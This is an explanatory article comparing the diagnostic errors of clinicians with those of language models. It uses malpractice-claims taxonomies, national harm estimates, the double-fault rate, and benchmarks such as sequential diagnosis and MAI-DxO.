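# How the diagnostic errors of language models compare with those of clinicians

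## What a diagnostic error is and how two error profiles can be compared

A diagnostic error is a diagnosis that is missed, wrong or delayed, or one that is right but never reaches the patient. Both clinicians and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make such errors. A second opinion from either helps only those patients whose first diagnosis would be wrong and whose second would be right. A model's value as a check on a clinician therefore depends on which cases it gets wrong as well as how many. An error profile describes how a diagnostician's errors are distributed across the steps of diagnosis, diseases, biases and individual cases.

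### One patient with chest pain

*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by a committee of 21 experts for the US National Academies, describes a real patient, Carolyn, who came to a hospital emergency department with chest pain, nausea, sweating and pain running through her left arm. Later research often uses the report's definition of diagnostic error.

Diagnosis usually begins with the history, which covers the patient's symptoms, when they began, past illnesses, medicines, and diseases in the family. Carolyn's history alone suggested a heart problem, because clinicians often regard her combination of symptoms as typical of a heart attack.

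A physical examination normally follows, and the diagnosis can depend on it. Jeff, another patient in the same book, also arrived with chest pain, and his electrocardiogram (EKG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) was normal. Then his leg began to hurt. Clinicians examined him again, found his left leg and foot swollen, and ordered a CT scan of his chest. The scan showed an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the main artery leaving the heart, and a helicopter took him to another hospital for surgery.

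The clinician uses the history and examination to draw up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the diseases that could explain the findings. For someone like Carolyn, the list would ordinarily include a heart attack and an aortic dissection, either of which can kill within hours, and acid reflux, which is common and mostly harmless. The clinician then moves diseases up or down the list based on test results. Carolyn had an EKG, blood tests, a chest X-ray and a treadmill stress test, and all the results were normal.

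The chance that a patient with a normal test result has a disease depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 400 of 1,000 patients with symptoms like these have heart disease, and that the tests come back normal in 20% of those who have it and 90% of those who do not. Then 80 patients with heart disease and 540 without it would have normal results, so about 13% of the 620 patients with normal results would have heart disease. Carolyn's clinician settled on acid reflux, noting that she was in the right demographic for it, and dismissed her question about the pain in her arm.

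The last step is follow-up, when a wrong diagnosis can still be discovered because a late result arrives or the patient doesn't improve. Carolyn left the hospital less than five hours after her symptoms began. She grew steadily worse over the next two weeks and went back, and this time the clinicians found serious heart disease. An artery that was 99 percent blocked had caused a heart attack.

Clinicians rarely go through these steps just once and in order. The National Academies describe a cycle in which clinicians gather information, interpret it, form a working diagnosis and ask whether they know enough to stop. Other schemes divide the process differently. Gordon Schiff and colleagues, for example, list seven stages, with access to care at the beginning and referral to other clinicians near the end.

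### What counts as an error

The National Academies define diagnostic error as the failure to "establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem(s)" or to "communicate that explanation to the patient". A diagnosis is inaccurate if it differs from the patient's true condition, or if it is too vague or incomplete, although a provisional diagnosis may be vague for a while without being an error. The National Academies set no time limit for "timely" because some conditions need an answer within minutes and others reasonably take months. They also distinguish error from overdiagnosis, which is the correct detection of a disease that would never have troubled the patient.

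By this definition, Carolyn's first visit involved a diagnostic error regardless of her clinician's reasoning, because the explanation she received was wrong. *Diagnostic error in the emergency department*, an analysis of incident reports, gives almost the same example of a wrong diagnosis, in which a patient with a heart attack is told that the pain is acid indigestion.

Other definitions also require a fault in the reasoning or the work-up. In a scheme summarised by the National Academies, David Newman-Toker separates failures in the diagnostic process from wrong diagnostic labels. When both occur, the error was preventable. Carolyn's case seems to be of this kind, since her clinician dismissed a symptom that did not fit. The label can also be wrong despite sound work, when a disease presents in a very unusual way. The committee uses the term "near miss" for a faulty process that still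 ends in the right label. In its example, a radiologist reports nothing significant on a chest X-ray, but a primary care clinician looks at the same image and spots a finding that needs follow-up. People who propose a language model as a second reader hope it will turn more errors into near misses of this kind.

Error rates depend on the definition of diagnostic error. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* reports that no single definition has become universal, which makes rates hard to compare across studies. The National Academies add that expert reviewers often disagree about whether an error occurred, even when they have the full chart.

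Errors also divide into errors of omission, which leave out a diagnosis, test or action that the patient needed, and errors of commission, which put forward one that is wrong or harmful. Carolyn's clinician made both by suggesting reflux and leaving out heart disease. A single wrong diagnosis involves both, because it leaves out the right one. A longer answer may involve only commission, as when a list of ten diseases and twenty tests omits nothing but still sends the patient for many needless and risky investigations. The two types also cause different harms, and *Framing diagnostic error* sets out Newman-Toker's distinction between harm from failing to treat a condition that is present and harm from treating one that is absent.

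### What a language model receives and returns

A user who wants a diagnosis from a language model gives it an instruction and a text about the patient. The model typically returns a ranked list of diseases with reasons, and sometimes a list of tests to do next. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians and the model the same form to fill in for *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial from the GPT-4 era. The form had space for three candidate diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps.

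Most such tests use only text. Researchers quoted in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* point out that clinicians also take in images, sounds and nonverbal cues. Somebody has to turn what clinicians see into text before a model can use it, and the wording can hint at the diagnosis. Goh and colleagues therefore replaced the technical term "livedo reticularis" in their cases, which points an expert towards particular diseases, with a plain description of a purple, red, lacy rash.

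Graders then compare the answer with a reference diagnosis, the one they count as correct, and the score depends heavily on how strictly they do so. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) reports how an early OpenAI reasoning model did on 143 published cases. The model's list of diagnoses included the correct disease in 78% of cases but ranked it first in only 52%. One patient had a skin infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*. The model put anthrax first, tularemia second and the correct infection third, and the answer scored five out of five because the list contained the correct diagnosis. The same answer counts as an error under top-1 accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the first-ranked diagnosis is correct.

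### Three settings for a test

The oldest and most common setting is the complete vignette, a written case that supplies the history, examination and test results all at once. Goh and colleagues used six such vignettes, adapted from real patients. Vignettes are cheap and allow many people to answer the same question. But by the time the model sees the case, someone has already asked the right questions, ordered the tests and left out most of what was irrelevant. A vignette of Carolyn's visit, for example, would mention the arm pain. Such a test can therefore reveal mistakes in the differential and in interpretation, but few mistakes in gathering information.

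When a case is revealed step by step, the diagnostician has to choose what information to gather. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) converted 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into encounters that open with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or model can then ask questions, order specific tests, or give a final diagnosis, which they can do only once. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case file, releases only what the diagnostician asks for, and refuses vague requests.

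In early trials the gatekeeper answered "not available" whenever a test was missing from the published case, which revealed that the diagnostician was pursuing the wrong diagnosis. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent plausible results instead. Physicians who checked 508 of its replies flagged eight as potentially problematic and judged that none gave away the diagnosis. This setup can show when a diagnostician never asks about the arm or stops too early. Its weaknesses are that journals publish cases because they are puzzling and that some of the findings are invented.

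Real patient records are the least tidy. In one part of their work, Brodeur and colleagues used records from a Boston emergency department at three points: triage by a nurse, assessment by the emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. The triage record contained little beyond age, sex, vital signs, the main complaint and the nurse's notes. Later records added examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports. Two physicians read each patient's entire file, including follow-up visits, to establish the reference diagnosis.

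The main advantage of these records is that nobody had cleaned them up for a test. But clinicians decided what went into them. The triage data included a presumptive diagnosis, and the emergency physician's notes included the physician's reasoning. A model that reads them may adopt the clinician's opinion, including any mistakes, and it cannot consider a symptom that nobody wrote down.

Scores from all three settings cover only the first half of the National Academies' definition, mainly accuracy. They don't measure whether the patient hears and understands the explanation.

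### Why equal accuracy can hide different errors

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced an October 2026 study of the company's MAI-DxO system. The system solved 83% of very hard simulated cases, while generalist physicians with reference materials solved 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The best systems thus do better than generalists working alone on written cases, but results on simulated cases cannot show that hospital patients would fare better.

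A clinician cannot learn from either figure in such a comparison whether the model will be right on the patients the clinician gets wrong. If a group of clinicians correctly diagnoses 900 of 1,000 patients, two models that are also 90% accurate can still differ in which patients they misdiagnose. Model A fails on the same 100 patients as the clinicians, while Model B fails on 100 others. The middle column of the table adds a third model whose errors are independent of the clinicians', so it misdiagnoses a tenth of the patients they get wrong and a tenth of those they get right.

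| Per 1,000 patients | Model A: same patients | Unconnected errors | Model B: other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses by clinicians | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong diagnoses by the model | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Both wrong (shared errors) | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Clinician wrong, model right | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Clinician right, model wrong | 0 | 90 | 100 |

The double-fault rate is the share of all cases that both the clinicians and the model get wrong. It is 10% for model A, 1% for the unconnected model and 0% for model B. If clinicians err at rate *c* and the double-fault rate is *d*, the model can correct at most *c* − *d* of all cases. For model A that is zero. Model A may even do harm, because if it repeats the clinicians' wrong answers, its agreement will look like confirmation. If it gives different wrong answers, the disagreement at least shows that there is an error, although neither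 the model nor the clinicians have the right diagnosis.

Model B is by far the better partner because its errors complement the clinicians'. However, the clinicians and the model give different diagnoses for 200 patients, and each is right on about half of them. Clinicians who always defer to the model still end up with 100 errors, but on different patients. Working with the model reduces errors only if someone can tell, for each patient, whether to believe the clinician or the model.

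### Four meanings of "the same place"

The question of whether models and clinicians make the same errors can have four meanings, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for the others.

Errors on different diseases may come from the same step in diagnosis. In another of the National Academies' examples, a 33-year-old woman on oral contraceptives saw her clinician about a painful, swollen thigh and went home with antibiotics. Three days later she had chest pain and was short of breath because a clot had reached her lungs. Her disease was different from Carolyn's, but both clinicians had the telling finding and gave it too little weight. A model might share that weakness, or it might weigh findings well once it has them but fail to ask for them. Only a stepwise test would expose the second problem.

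Clinicians and a model can also both err unusually often on the same disease. Separate studies with separate patients can show, for example, that both miss an unusually high share of heart attacks, but cannot show whether the missed patients are alike. Clinicians might overlook heart attacks in women with normal tests, while the model overlooks them in patients whose notes mention anxiety. Both would then have a high miss rate, but each would still catch many of the heart attacks the other missed.

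Language models and clinicians share a bias when both tend towards the same kind of wrong answer. Carolyn's clinician reasoned from her demographic group and stopped there, which looks like premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis before considering reasonable alternatives. One case cannot prove a bias, because the clinician might have reached the same conclusion by carefully weighing the normal tests. Experimenters can get stronger evidence by changing one detail that should not matter, or by adding a misleading suggestion, and checking whether the answer changes.

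Finally, a clinician and a model may misdiagnose the same patients. The double-fault rate measures only this kind of similarity, which matters most directly to a hospital looking for a second opinion. To calculate it, researchers need both to diagnose the same patients, and they need the individual answers because average scores don't show which patients each got wrong. The reasons for a shared error may differ. A clinician may miss a heart attack because they never asked about arm pain, while a model that knew about the pain may miss it by blaming a strained muscle. The steps, diseases and biases involved in errors still matter to the hospital because it would have to use them to guess, before the outcome is known, which patients both will get wrong.

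## How clinicians' diagnostic errors are classified and which ones cause serious harm

Researchers have collected clinicians' diagnostic errors from autopsies, surveys, lawsuits and hospital charts, and sorted them by cause, step in the diagnostic process and disease. Together these collections give a usable but patchy profile of clinicians' errors, because severe injuries are more likely than mild ones to lead to a lawsuit or an autopsy, and because the same mistake can fall into different categories under different coding schemes.

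### Three ways to classify an error

Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, classified by cause the errors in 100 cases involving internists, who treat adults' general medical problems. The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the clinical diagnosis, from hospital quality reviews and from voluntary reports. The researchers read the records and, where they could, interviewed the clinicians. Ninety cases involved injury, including 33 deaths.

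Their scheme separates cognitive causes, which lie in the clinician's thinking, from system-related causes such as poor procedures, inefficient processes and weak teamwork or communication. A "no-fault" category covers errors that neither explains. Cognitive factors contributed to 74 cases and system-related factors to 65, while seven cases were purely no-fault, so 46 cases had both kinds of cause, 28 had only cognitive ones and 19 had only system-related ones.

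The most common cognitive problem was faulty synthesis, in which clinicians failed to put together correctly the findings they already had. The most common single cause was premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before considering reasonable alternatives. Clinicians seldom lacked the necessary knowledge. If that holds generally, a language model's wide knowledge of diseases would help clinicians less than one might expect, and its main use would be to prompt them to reconsider a diagnosis they had already settled on.

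In *Diagnostic Error in Medicine*, Schiff, Hasan and colleagues (2009) sorted errors by the step of the diagnostic process where they occurred, using the Diagnostic Error Evaluation and Research (DEER) taxonomy. Each of its seven stages, from access to care through testing and assessment to follow-up, has lettered codes for what went wrong. For example, code 4A is a failure or delay in ordering a needed test, and 4H is a misread scan or laboratory sample. Code 5A is a failure or delay in considering the right diagnosis, and 5C is too much weight on a competing one. When several things went wrong, the coders gave the primary code to the step that contributed most.

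Schiff and colleagues asked physicians, by mail and at hospital teaching meetings, to describe three diagnostic errors that they had made or seen. This produced 583 usable cases from 283 physicians, who had made 30% of the errors themselves and seen others make most of the rest. Testing accounted for 44% of the errors, assessment for 32%, history and examination for 10% each, and referral for 3%. The most common single failure, at 19%, was not considering the correct diagnosis or considering it late.

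Assigning these codes takes a good deal of judgement. When two investigators independently coded 60 of the cases, their agreement on which step failed was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The list of codes has since grown, and the Betsy Lehman Center's *Diagnosis Error Evaluation and Research (DEER) Taxonomy* (2023) has extra codes for specimens that arrive late or not at all and for findings that providers fail to pass on to each other.

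CRICO, a malpractice insurer linked to Harvard's medical institutions, also classifies diagnostic errors by step. *Analyzing the Diagnostic Process* divides diagnosis into 12 steps in three phases: initial assessment, testing, and follow-up and coordination. CRICO can code one case as a failure at several steps, whereas a case gets only one primary DEER code.

### One missed blood clot under each scheme

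A case from Schiff's survey shows how the schemes differ. A patient with a history of pneumonia and lung abscess suddenly became short of breath because of a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. The patient had neither a fever nor a raised white cell count, which are usual signs of infection, but had been immobile for two or three days, which makes clots more likely. The clinicians ignored the patient's fast heartbeat and breathing, and mistook the embolism for a recurrence of pneumonia.

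Schiff and colleagues coded this case 5C. The other two rows of the table show the same short description classified under Graber's and CRICO's published categories.

| Scheme | Code for the missed clot | What the code brings out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graber and colleagues | Cognitive: faulty synthesis, probably with premature closure | The clinicians had the telling findings and stopped at pneumonia | When in the visit it happened, and whether workload or poor communication played a part |
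| Schiff and colleagues (DEER) | Assessment, 5C | An old diagnosis outweighed the new findings | Why it did, and whether anyone thought of a clot at all (5A) |
| CRICO | Evaluation of symptoms and differential diagnosis, plus test ordering if nobody requested a scan for clots | One narrow idea can spoil several steps in a row | Which of the failures mattered most |

A hospital planning a second opinion needs to know the step at which the error occurs to decide when to ask, and the cause to help decide whom to ask. Here, that means asking before treatment for pneumonia begins, and asking someone who has not already heard that the patient has pneumonia.

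Such a reader would miss some errors anyway. Another physician in the survey described two patients with the same name whose blood results were swapped because nursing staff had mislabelled the samples. A clinician or model reading either chart would see real results from the wrong patient, and could catch the mistake only if those results conflicted with the rest of the record.

### The diseases behind serious harm in malpractice claims

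In *Serious misdiagnosis-related harms in malpractice claims*, Newman-Toker, Schaffer and colleagues (2019) studied which diseases cause the most harm when clinicians miss them. They used CRICO's national database, which pools claims from insurers across the country and held 28.7% of all US malpractice claims from 2006 to 2015, the period they studied. They chose closed claims, which have been settled, dropped or decided in court, because the whole file is available. Specialist coders, typically nurses with at least ten years' experience in quality or risk management, had read the medical and legal papers and recorded the diagnosis, the harm and the contributing causes.

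Of 55,377 closed cases, 11,592 (21%) involved a diagnostic error. Surgical and medical treatment each accounted for more cases, but diagnosis accounted for the largest share of serious-harm cases (34%) and of the total money paid out (28%). Serious harm here means death or a permanent injury at least as severe as the loss of an eye or a limb. It occurred in 7,379 of the diagnostic cases (3,912 deaths and 3,467 permanent disabilities).

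Three groups of disease, which the researchers call the "Big Three", made up 74.1% of these serious cases. The percentages in the table are shares of the serious cases in each setting.

| Disease group | All settings | Outpatient clinics | Emergency departments | Hospital inpatients | Five leading diseases (serious cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 37.8% | 62% | 8% | 11% | Lung (472), breast (434), colorectal (334), prostate (147), melanoma (142) |
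| Vascular events | 22.8% | 15% | 40% | 28% | Stroke (424), heart attack (367), clots in the veins or lungs (239), aortic aneurysm and dissection (191), clots in other arteries (123) |
| Infections | 13.5% | 7% | 21% | 20% | Sepsis (179), meningitis and encephalitis (136), spinal abscess (131), pneumonia (97), endocarditis (57) |
| All others | 25.9% | 16% | 31% | 41% | |

The 15 named diseases account for 47.1% of the serious cases. Most are familiar to any doctor. They include sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection, and endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining. The least common of the 15 is spinal abscess, a pocket of pus that can press on the spinal cord.

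More than 70% of the serious cases arose in clinics and emergency departments, and these two settings have almost opposite mixes of disease. Patients take the early symptoms of cancer to a clinic because the disease develops over weeks or months, while strokes and severe infections develop over hours or days and bring patients to the emergency department. Among children, however, infections outnumber cancers and vascular events even in clinic cases. On the wards, two-fifths of the serious cases fall outside the Big Three, so testing a model on all 15 diseases would still leave out many serious inpatient cases.

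Counting only deaths would misrepresent the harm. In these claims, a missed stroke was nearly twice as likely to disable the patient as to kill, and a missed spinal abscess was four times as likely. Missed lung cancer was more often fatal than disabling.

### The steps at which diagnosis failed

CRICO found failures of initial assessment in 58% of its diagnostic cases, follow-up failures in 46% and testing failures in 29%. Among individual steps, the differential diagnosis failed most often, in 34% of cases, when clinicians focused too narrowly, listed no alternatives, or relied on a chronic condition or previous diagnosis. Test ordering came next at 31%, followed by the evaluation of symptoms at 26% and the interpretation of tests at 23%. History-taking and physical examination failed in only 7% of cases, and access to care in 1%.

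According to CRICO's *CBS Report* (2015), the analysis covered more than 4,700 cases filed between 2008 and 2012. *Malpractice Risks in the Diagnostic Process*, CRICO's summary of the same work, mentions about 2,600 cases, all from outpatient care. The figures may therefore fit clinics better than hospital wards.

In the claims study, Newman-Toker and colleagues found an even heavier share for thinking. Among serious cases with at least one identified cause, 85.7% involved clinical judgement, 34.9% communication and 22.0% clinical systems, such as the handling of test results. The five most common specific causes all belonged to clinical judgement:

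- failing to order a diagnostic test, or ordering it late
- focusing narrowly, without a differential diagnosis
- failing to reconcile symptoms, signs or results that mattered
- failing to get a consultation or referral, or getting it late
- misinterpreting scans, tissue samples or other studies

Only 5.4% of the serious cases had communication or system causes without a failure of judgement, whereas Graber and colleagues had found system-related causes alone in 19 of their 100 cases.

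Schiff's survey seems to conflict with the claims data too, since testing failures outnumbered assessment failures there. Much of the conflict comes from differences in classification. When a clinician never orders a needed test, the error is a testing failure in DEER, a failure of initial assessment in CRICO's step coding, and a failure of judgement in the claims study. Unordered and late tests made up about 11% of Schiff's cases. Moving them into assessment would change the split from 44% testing and 32% assessment to roughly 33% and 43%. Schiff and colleagues doubted that the two could be separated, because a clinician who never thinks of a disease will not order the test for it. Any step-by-step comparison of a model with clinicians therefore has to classify unordered tests the same way for both.

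CRICO's 46% figure for follow-up failures is broad and includes missing referrals and patients who did not keep to the plan. In the claims study, 8.5% of the serious cases involved either of two narrower failures, in which a patient never received a test result or nobody followed up a new finding. The rate was 15.6% for cancers and 3.8% for vascular events. A cancer work-up takes many visits, and a result can be lost at each one. Even so, Newman-Toker and colleagues judged that better reporting of results would by itself prevent no more than about 2–4% of serious harms, because most of these cases also involved a failure of judgement.

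They are less sure than Graber that clinicians have the necessary knowledge. Citing later research, they suggest that many reasoning failures come from gaps in knowledge. The claims codes can't show whether this is true, because a narrow differential looks the same in a file whether the clinician forgot the right disease or never learned to recognise it.

### Which errors reach a claims database

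These figures include a diagnostic error only if someone blames the care for an injury and makes a claim. Newman-Toker and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1.5% of negligent events lead to a claim. Whether a patient makes a claim depends far more on how bad the injury is than on whether the care was poor, so a missed fracture that heals anyway will rarely appear. A claim also doesn't establish that the clinician was at fault, and only 41% of the serious cases ended in a payment.

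Patients who file claims are also unusually young. Their median age in the serious cases was 51, compared with about 67 for patients with vascular events and about 64 for patients with infections in national hospital data. Claims therefore probably provide too little information about how clinicians misdiagnose older patients, who often have several illnesses at once.

Cancer is almost certainly over-represented among the claims. It is several times rarer than the vascular events and infections in the study, yet it produced more claims than both combined. Newman-Toker and colleagues suggest that a missed cancer is easier to prove, because it grows slowly enough for clinicians to miss several opportunities to diagnose it, and because there may be evidence such as an old X-ray that shows the tumour.

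Hindsight probably inflates the share of errors put down to poor judgement in both collections, though nobody can tell from the files by how much. The coders found at least one fault in 97.5% of the serious cases, but they worked from files that included the outcome. Some of those faults may have been much harder to see at the time. A fast heartbeat in the notes looks like an obvious clue once a reader knows about the clot. Schiff's physicians had also learned the correct diagnosis by the time they recalled their errors.

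Newman-Toker and colleagues compared their results from malpractice claims with physician surveys, chart reviews and autopsies. The Big Three's combined share changed little. They accounted for 74.1% of serious harms in claims and 75.8% (a corrected figure) in the surveys, and for 75.3% of deaths in claims and 81.2% at autopsy. The share of each category varied much more. Cancers fell from 37.8% of serious harms in claims to 25.6% in the surveys. Infections rose from 15% of deaths in claims to 46% at autopsy, although many of the autopsies came from intensive care, where missed cancers are less common.

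The agreement on serious harm is also weaker support than it appears, because it rests on 207 errors from two surveys of physicians. One of these was Schiff's, which alone collected reports of 162 major errors.

### An estimate that starts from disease counts

In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) started with the number of Americans who get each disease, so that their total would not depend on which patients sue. They counted vascular events and infections using hospital discharge data and cancers using registries, then multiplied each count by the share of true cases that clinicians miss at first, according to clinical studies.

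Stroke illustrates the calculation. About 952,000 Americans have a stroke each year, and clinicians initially miss 17.5% of them, or about 166,000. In five studies of diagnostic errors in general, an average of 30.8% of errors ended in death or permanent disability. The researchers adjusted this average for each disease with a weight based on the severity of malpractice claims, which raised it to about 56% for stroke. They therefore estimated that missed strokes cause 94,000 serious harms a year.

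The same calculation for all the Big Three diseases gives 603,000 cases of serious harm a year. These diseases cause 75.8% of the serious harm in the physician surveys, so dividing by 0.758 gives the published total for all diseases of 795,000 cases a year, made up of 371,000 deaths and 424,000 permanent disabilities. The plausible range for this total is 598,000 to 1,023,000.

| Disease | Serious cases in claims, 2006–2015 | Share of true cases missed at first | Estimated serious harms a year |
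|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 424 | 17.5% | 94,000 |
| Sepsis | 179 | 9.9% | 79,000 |
| Pneumonia | 97 | 9.5% | 68,000 |
| Clots in the veins or lungs | 239 | 20.4% | 35,000 |
| Lung cancer | 472 | 22.5% | 32,000 |
| Aortic aneurysm and dissection | 191 | 35.6% | 21,000 |
| Breast cancer | 434 | 8.9% | 11,000 |
| Heart attack | 367 | 1.5% | 10,000 |
| Colorectal cancer | 334 | 9.6% | 8,000 |
| Spinal abscess | 131 | 62.1% | 5,000 |

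The ranking differs sharply from the one in claims. Infections cause 34.0% of all serious harm, vascular events 28.6% and cancers only 13.2%. Pneumonia, with fewer than a hundred serious claims in ten years, moves up to third. Clinicians nearly always catch heart attacks, and Carolyn's was one of the rare exceptions. Heart attacks appear often in lawsuits because they are common and the few misses are disastrous.

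These miss rates are the obvious benchmark for a model, but some are less reliable than others. The plausible range for sepsis is 2.8% to 20.6%. For cancers, the rate depends on how long a diagnosis must be delayed before researchers count it as an error, and the plausible range for colorectal cancer is 8.4% to 47.7%.

### Objections to the national estimate

Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, accept that the problem is very large but think 795,000 is too high. They mainly question the 30.8%. Two of the five studies it is based on, including Schiff's survey, asked physicians to recall errors, and physicians tend to remember the ones that ended badly. Two others reviewed charts selected for warning signs of harm, which probably also raises the figure. The fifth relied on voluntary incident reports, which probably lowers it.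 The research also did not compare these patients with similar patients who were diagnosed correctly, so it cannot show how many would have died anyway. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues therefore prefer to say that diagnostic errors contributed to the harm.

Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues also object to the counting of secondary diagnoses. A patient who comes to hospital for one illness may have another on the discharge list, and the estimate assumes that missing either is equally dangerous. When Newman-Toker and colleagues counted only principal diagnoses, their estimate was 549,000. Marang-van de Mheen's group considers this more accurate, reasoning that a disease that killed or disabled a patient would normally be listed first. Their argument is persuasive, and about half a million is the safer figure.

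In ACEP Now's *An Incorrect Report on Emergency Department Diagnostic Errors* (2023), emergency physicians criticized a related review, done for a US government agency, which estimated that errors in emergency departments cause 250,000 deaths a year. The review took its overall error rate from three small studies in Spain, Switzerland and Canada, with 1,758 patients in total. The Spanish study was done in Tenerife more than 15 years earlier. Half of its 500 patients had returned within 72 hours, and it counted a mismatch between diagnosis codes as an error without a full review of the case.

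This criticism does not directly affect the miss rates for stroke or sepsis, which came from separate studies of those diseases. But it does weaken a check that Newman-Toker and colleagues made on their total. They compared it with a second estimate of about 855,000, which was built up from care settings and drew on the same emergency department review.

None of this weakens the error profile much. The disputed 30.8% applies equally to every disease, so a lower figure would reduce the total without changing how the diseases rank. The ranking has a different weakness, because its severity weights still come from lawsuits.

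### What reviewers find in patients' charts

Chart reviews can find errors that patients never sued over and physicians don't remember. Two of the studies behind the 30.8% were chart reviews, but they picked charts with warning signs of harm, so their rates do not describe patients in general. In the claims study, Newman-Toker and colleagues show that extrapolating from such rates can give implausible totals. Researchers had estimated 12 million diagnostic errors a year in US primary care, and one of the chart reviews had found that 33% of errors led to serious permanent damage or death. Together these figures imply that diagnostic errors seriously harm at least 4 million people a year, including at least 1.7 million who die. Those deaths would be more than 60% of all US deaths, while autopsy studies point to 5–10%.

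The national estimate implies that about 105,000 hospital inpatients die each year from missed diagnoses. Newman-Toker and colleagues compared this with lower estimates of about 72,000, based on studies of harmful events in hospital, and about 82,000, based on autopsies. The uncertainty ranges of both lower estimates extend past 105,000.

Chart reviews also help to check which diseases clinicians miss. For the claims study, Newman-Toker and colleagues pooled 1,226 errors from reviews in primary care and emergency departments, physician surveys and incident reports. The Big Three made up 58.5% of these errors, close to their 61.7% share of all claims, regardless of severity. Cancers, however, made up only 15.4%, about half their share of claims. Newman-Toker and colleagues also cite a review of patient records and the work of Graber and Schiff as evidence that most diagnostic failures happen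 in bedside assessment and clinical reasoning. This makes it less likely that the prominence of poor judgement in claims is a product of lawsuits.

Reviewers who judge whether an error caused harm also know the outcome, so hindsight may inflate their figures, as it may inflate those from claims. They also cannot consider a symptom that nobody wrote down, and neither can a model reading the same record.

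### The profile to compare with a model's errors

Clinicians cause much of their serious diagnostic harm by missing common, dangerous diseases. CRICO remarks that in most claims "the missed diagnosis is not exotic". The miss rates suggest that clinicians overlook these diseases when they look like something milder. Chest pain prompts a standard search for a heart attack, and clinicians miss very few heart attacks. They miss more than half of spinal abscesses, which often begin as back pain, a symptom that is usually harmless. *An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* (2015), an analysis of a single case, lists atypical presentations and vague symptoms among the factors that make error more likely. There is less direct evidence about symptoms than about diseases, because the claims study sorted its cases by disease, setting and cause and did not count how many had unusual symptoms. A fair test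 for a model would therefore include many strokes, clots and infections, some of them resembling a minor complaint, rather than rely on puzzle cases from medical journals.

The typical failure of judgement is to settle on one explanation and discount whatever does not fit, and it tends to get worse with time. CRICO's *CBS Follow up and Coordination* describes the "momentum" that builds behind a preliminary diagnosis, so that a team member who later wants to start again has to slow down or redirect the others. A model that reads the record at that stage will find the first diagnosis repeated throughout. Experiments can test directly whether a suggested diagnosis sways the model, as they have done with clinicians.

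Failures of ordering and follow-up are harder to reproduce. Only a stepwise test can expose failures of ordering, and if it ends with the diagnosis, it cannot show whether anyone would have followed up on a late biopsy report. For cancers in outpatient clinics, where lost results are most common, a realistic test would have to run over several visits.

Almost all the errors in this profile are errors of omission. The national estimate counts only missed or delayed diagnoses, and leaves out harm from needless tests and from treatment for diseases that patients did not have. A model that named stroke, a blood clot and sepsis for every patient would miss none of them and would score very well on this measure. Newman-Toker and colleagues do not count it as an improvement when clinicians miss fewer diseases only by raising more false alarms, and the same standard has to apply to models.

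## The steps of diagnosis at which language models fail

Most studies of language models count only correct final answers. They seldom classify each wrong diagnosis by the step that went wrong, as a malpractice insurer does for clinicians. A few recent studies provide more evidence about individual steps by making models ask for each finding, requesting a differential diagnosis as well as a final answer, or checking a plan against a list of what it should contain. These studies suggest that current models gather information well when a test requires it, and that their most dangerous errors are mostly omissions.

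### Asking questions and ordering tests

In Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, which *Science* published in October 2026, the physician or model has to ask for each finding, as in the 2025 version of the benchmark by Nori and colleagues. Each medical test they order adds to a simulated bill. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) quotes Dominic King, head of Microsoft AI's health unit, criticizing older benchmarks: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

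MAI-DxO is a procedure that directs a language model, which in the main tests was OpenAI's GPT-5. The model plays a panel of five doctors, as DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases. A second picks up to three tests a round, trying to choose only those that could distinguish between the leading candidates. A third looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis, a fourth can veto expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks that the reasoning is consistent and the test names are valid. The system then asks another question, orders tests or gives a diagnosis, and the panel confers again whenever results come in.

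DoNews and Antipov (2026), in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, give these results for the 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*:

| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average test costs per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 22.3% | not given |
| Physicians with textbooks and the internet | 36.1% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
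| MAI-DxO, no budget | 83.2% | $5,431 |
| MAI-DxO, moderate budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| MAI-DxO, tight budget | 79.6% | $1,303 |

On a second set of 325 emergency department cases, MAI-DxO was right in 80.3% and the physicians in 46.8%.

Most of the panel's lead over the physicians came from GPT-5 itself, which alone scored 42.8 percentage points higher than physicians with references. The panel added 4.3 points, or about 13 cases, but that is still a fifth of the roughly 64 cases GPT-5 got wrong on its own. The panel also cut test costs by more than a third.

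Older models did much worse at this. *AgentClinic* had them question a simulated patient for up to 20 exchanges before they had to name a disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was correct in 62% of cases, GPT-4 in 52% and GPT-4o in 34%, while three physicians averaged 54% with a very wide margin of error. The cases differ from Microsoft's, so the two sets of scores don't form a single trend, but GPT-5's result strongly suggests that language models can diagnose even when they have to collect the findings themselves.

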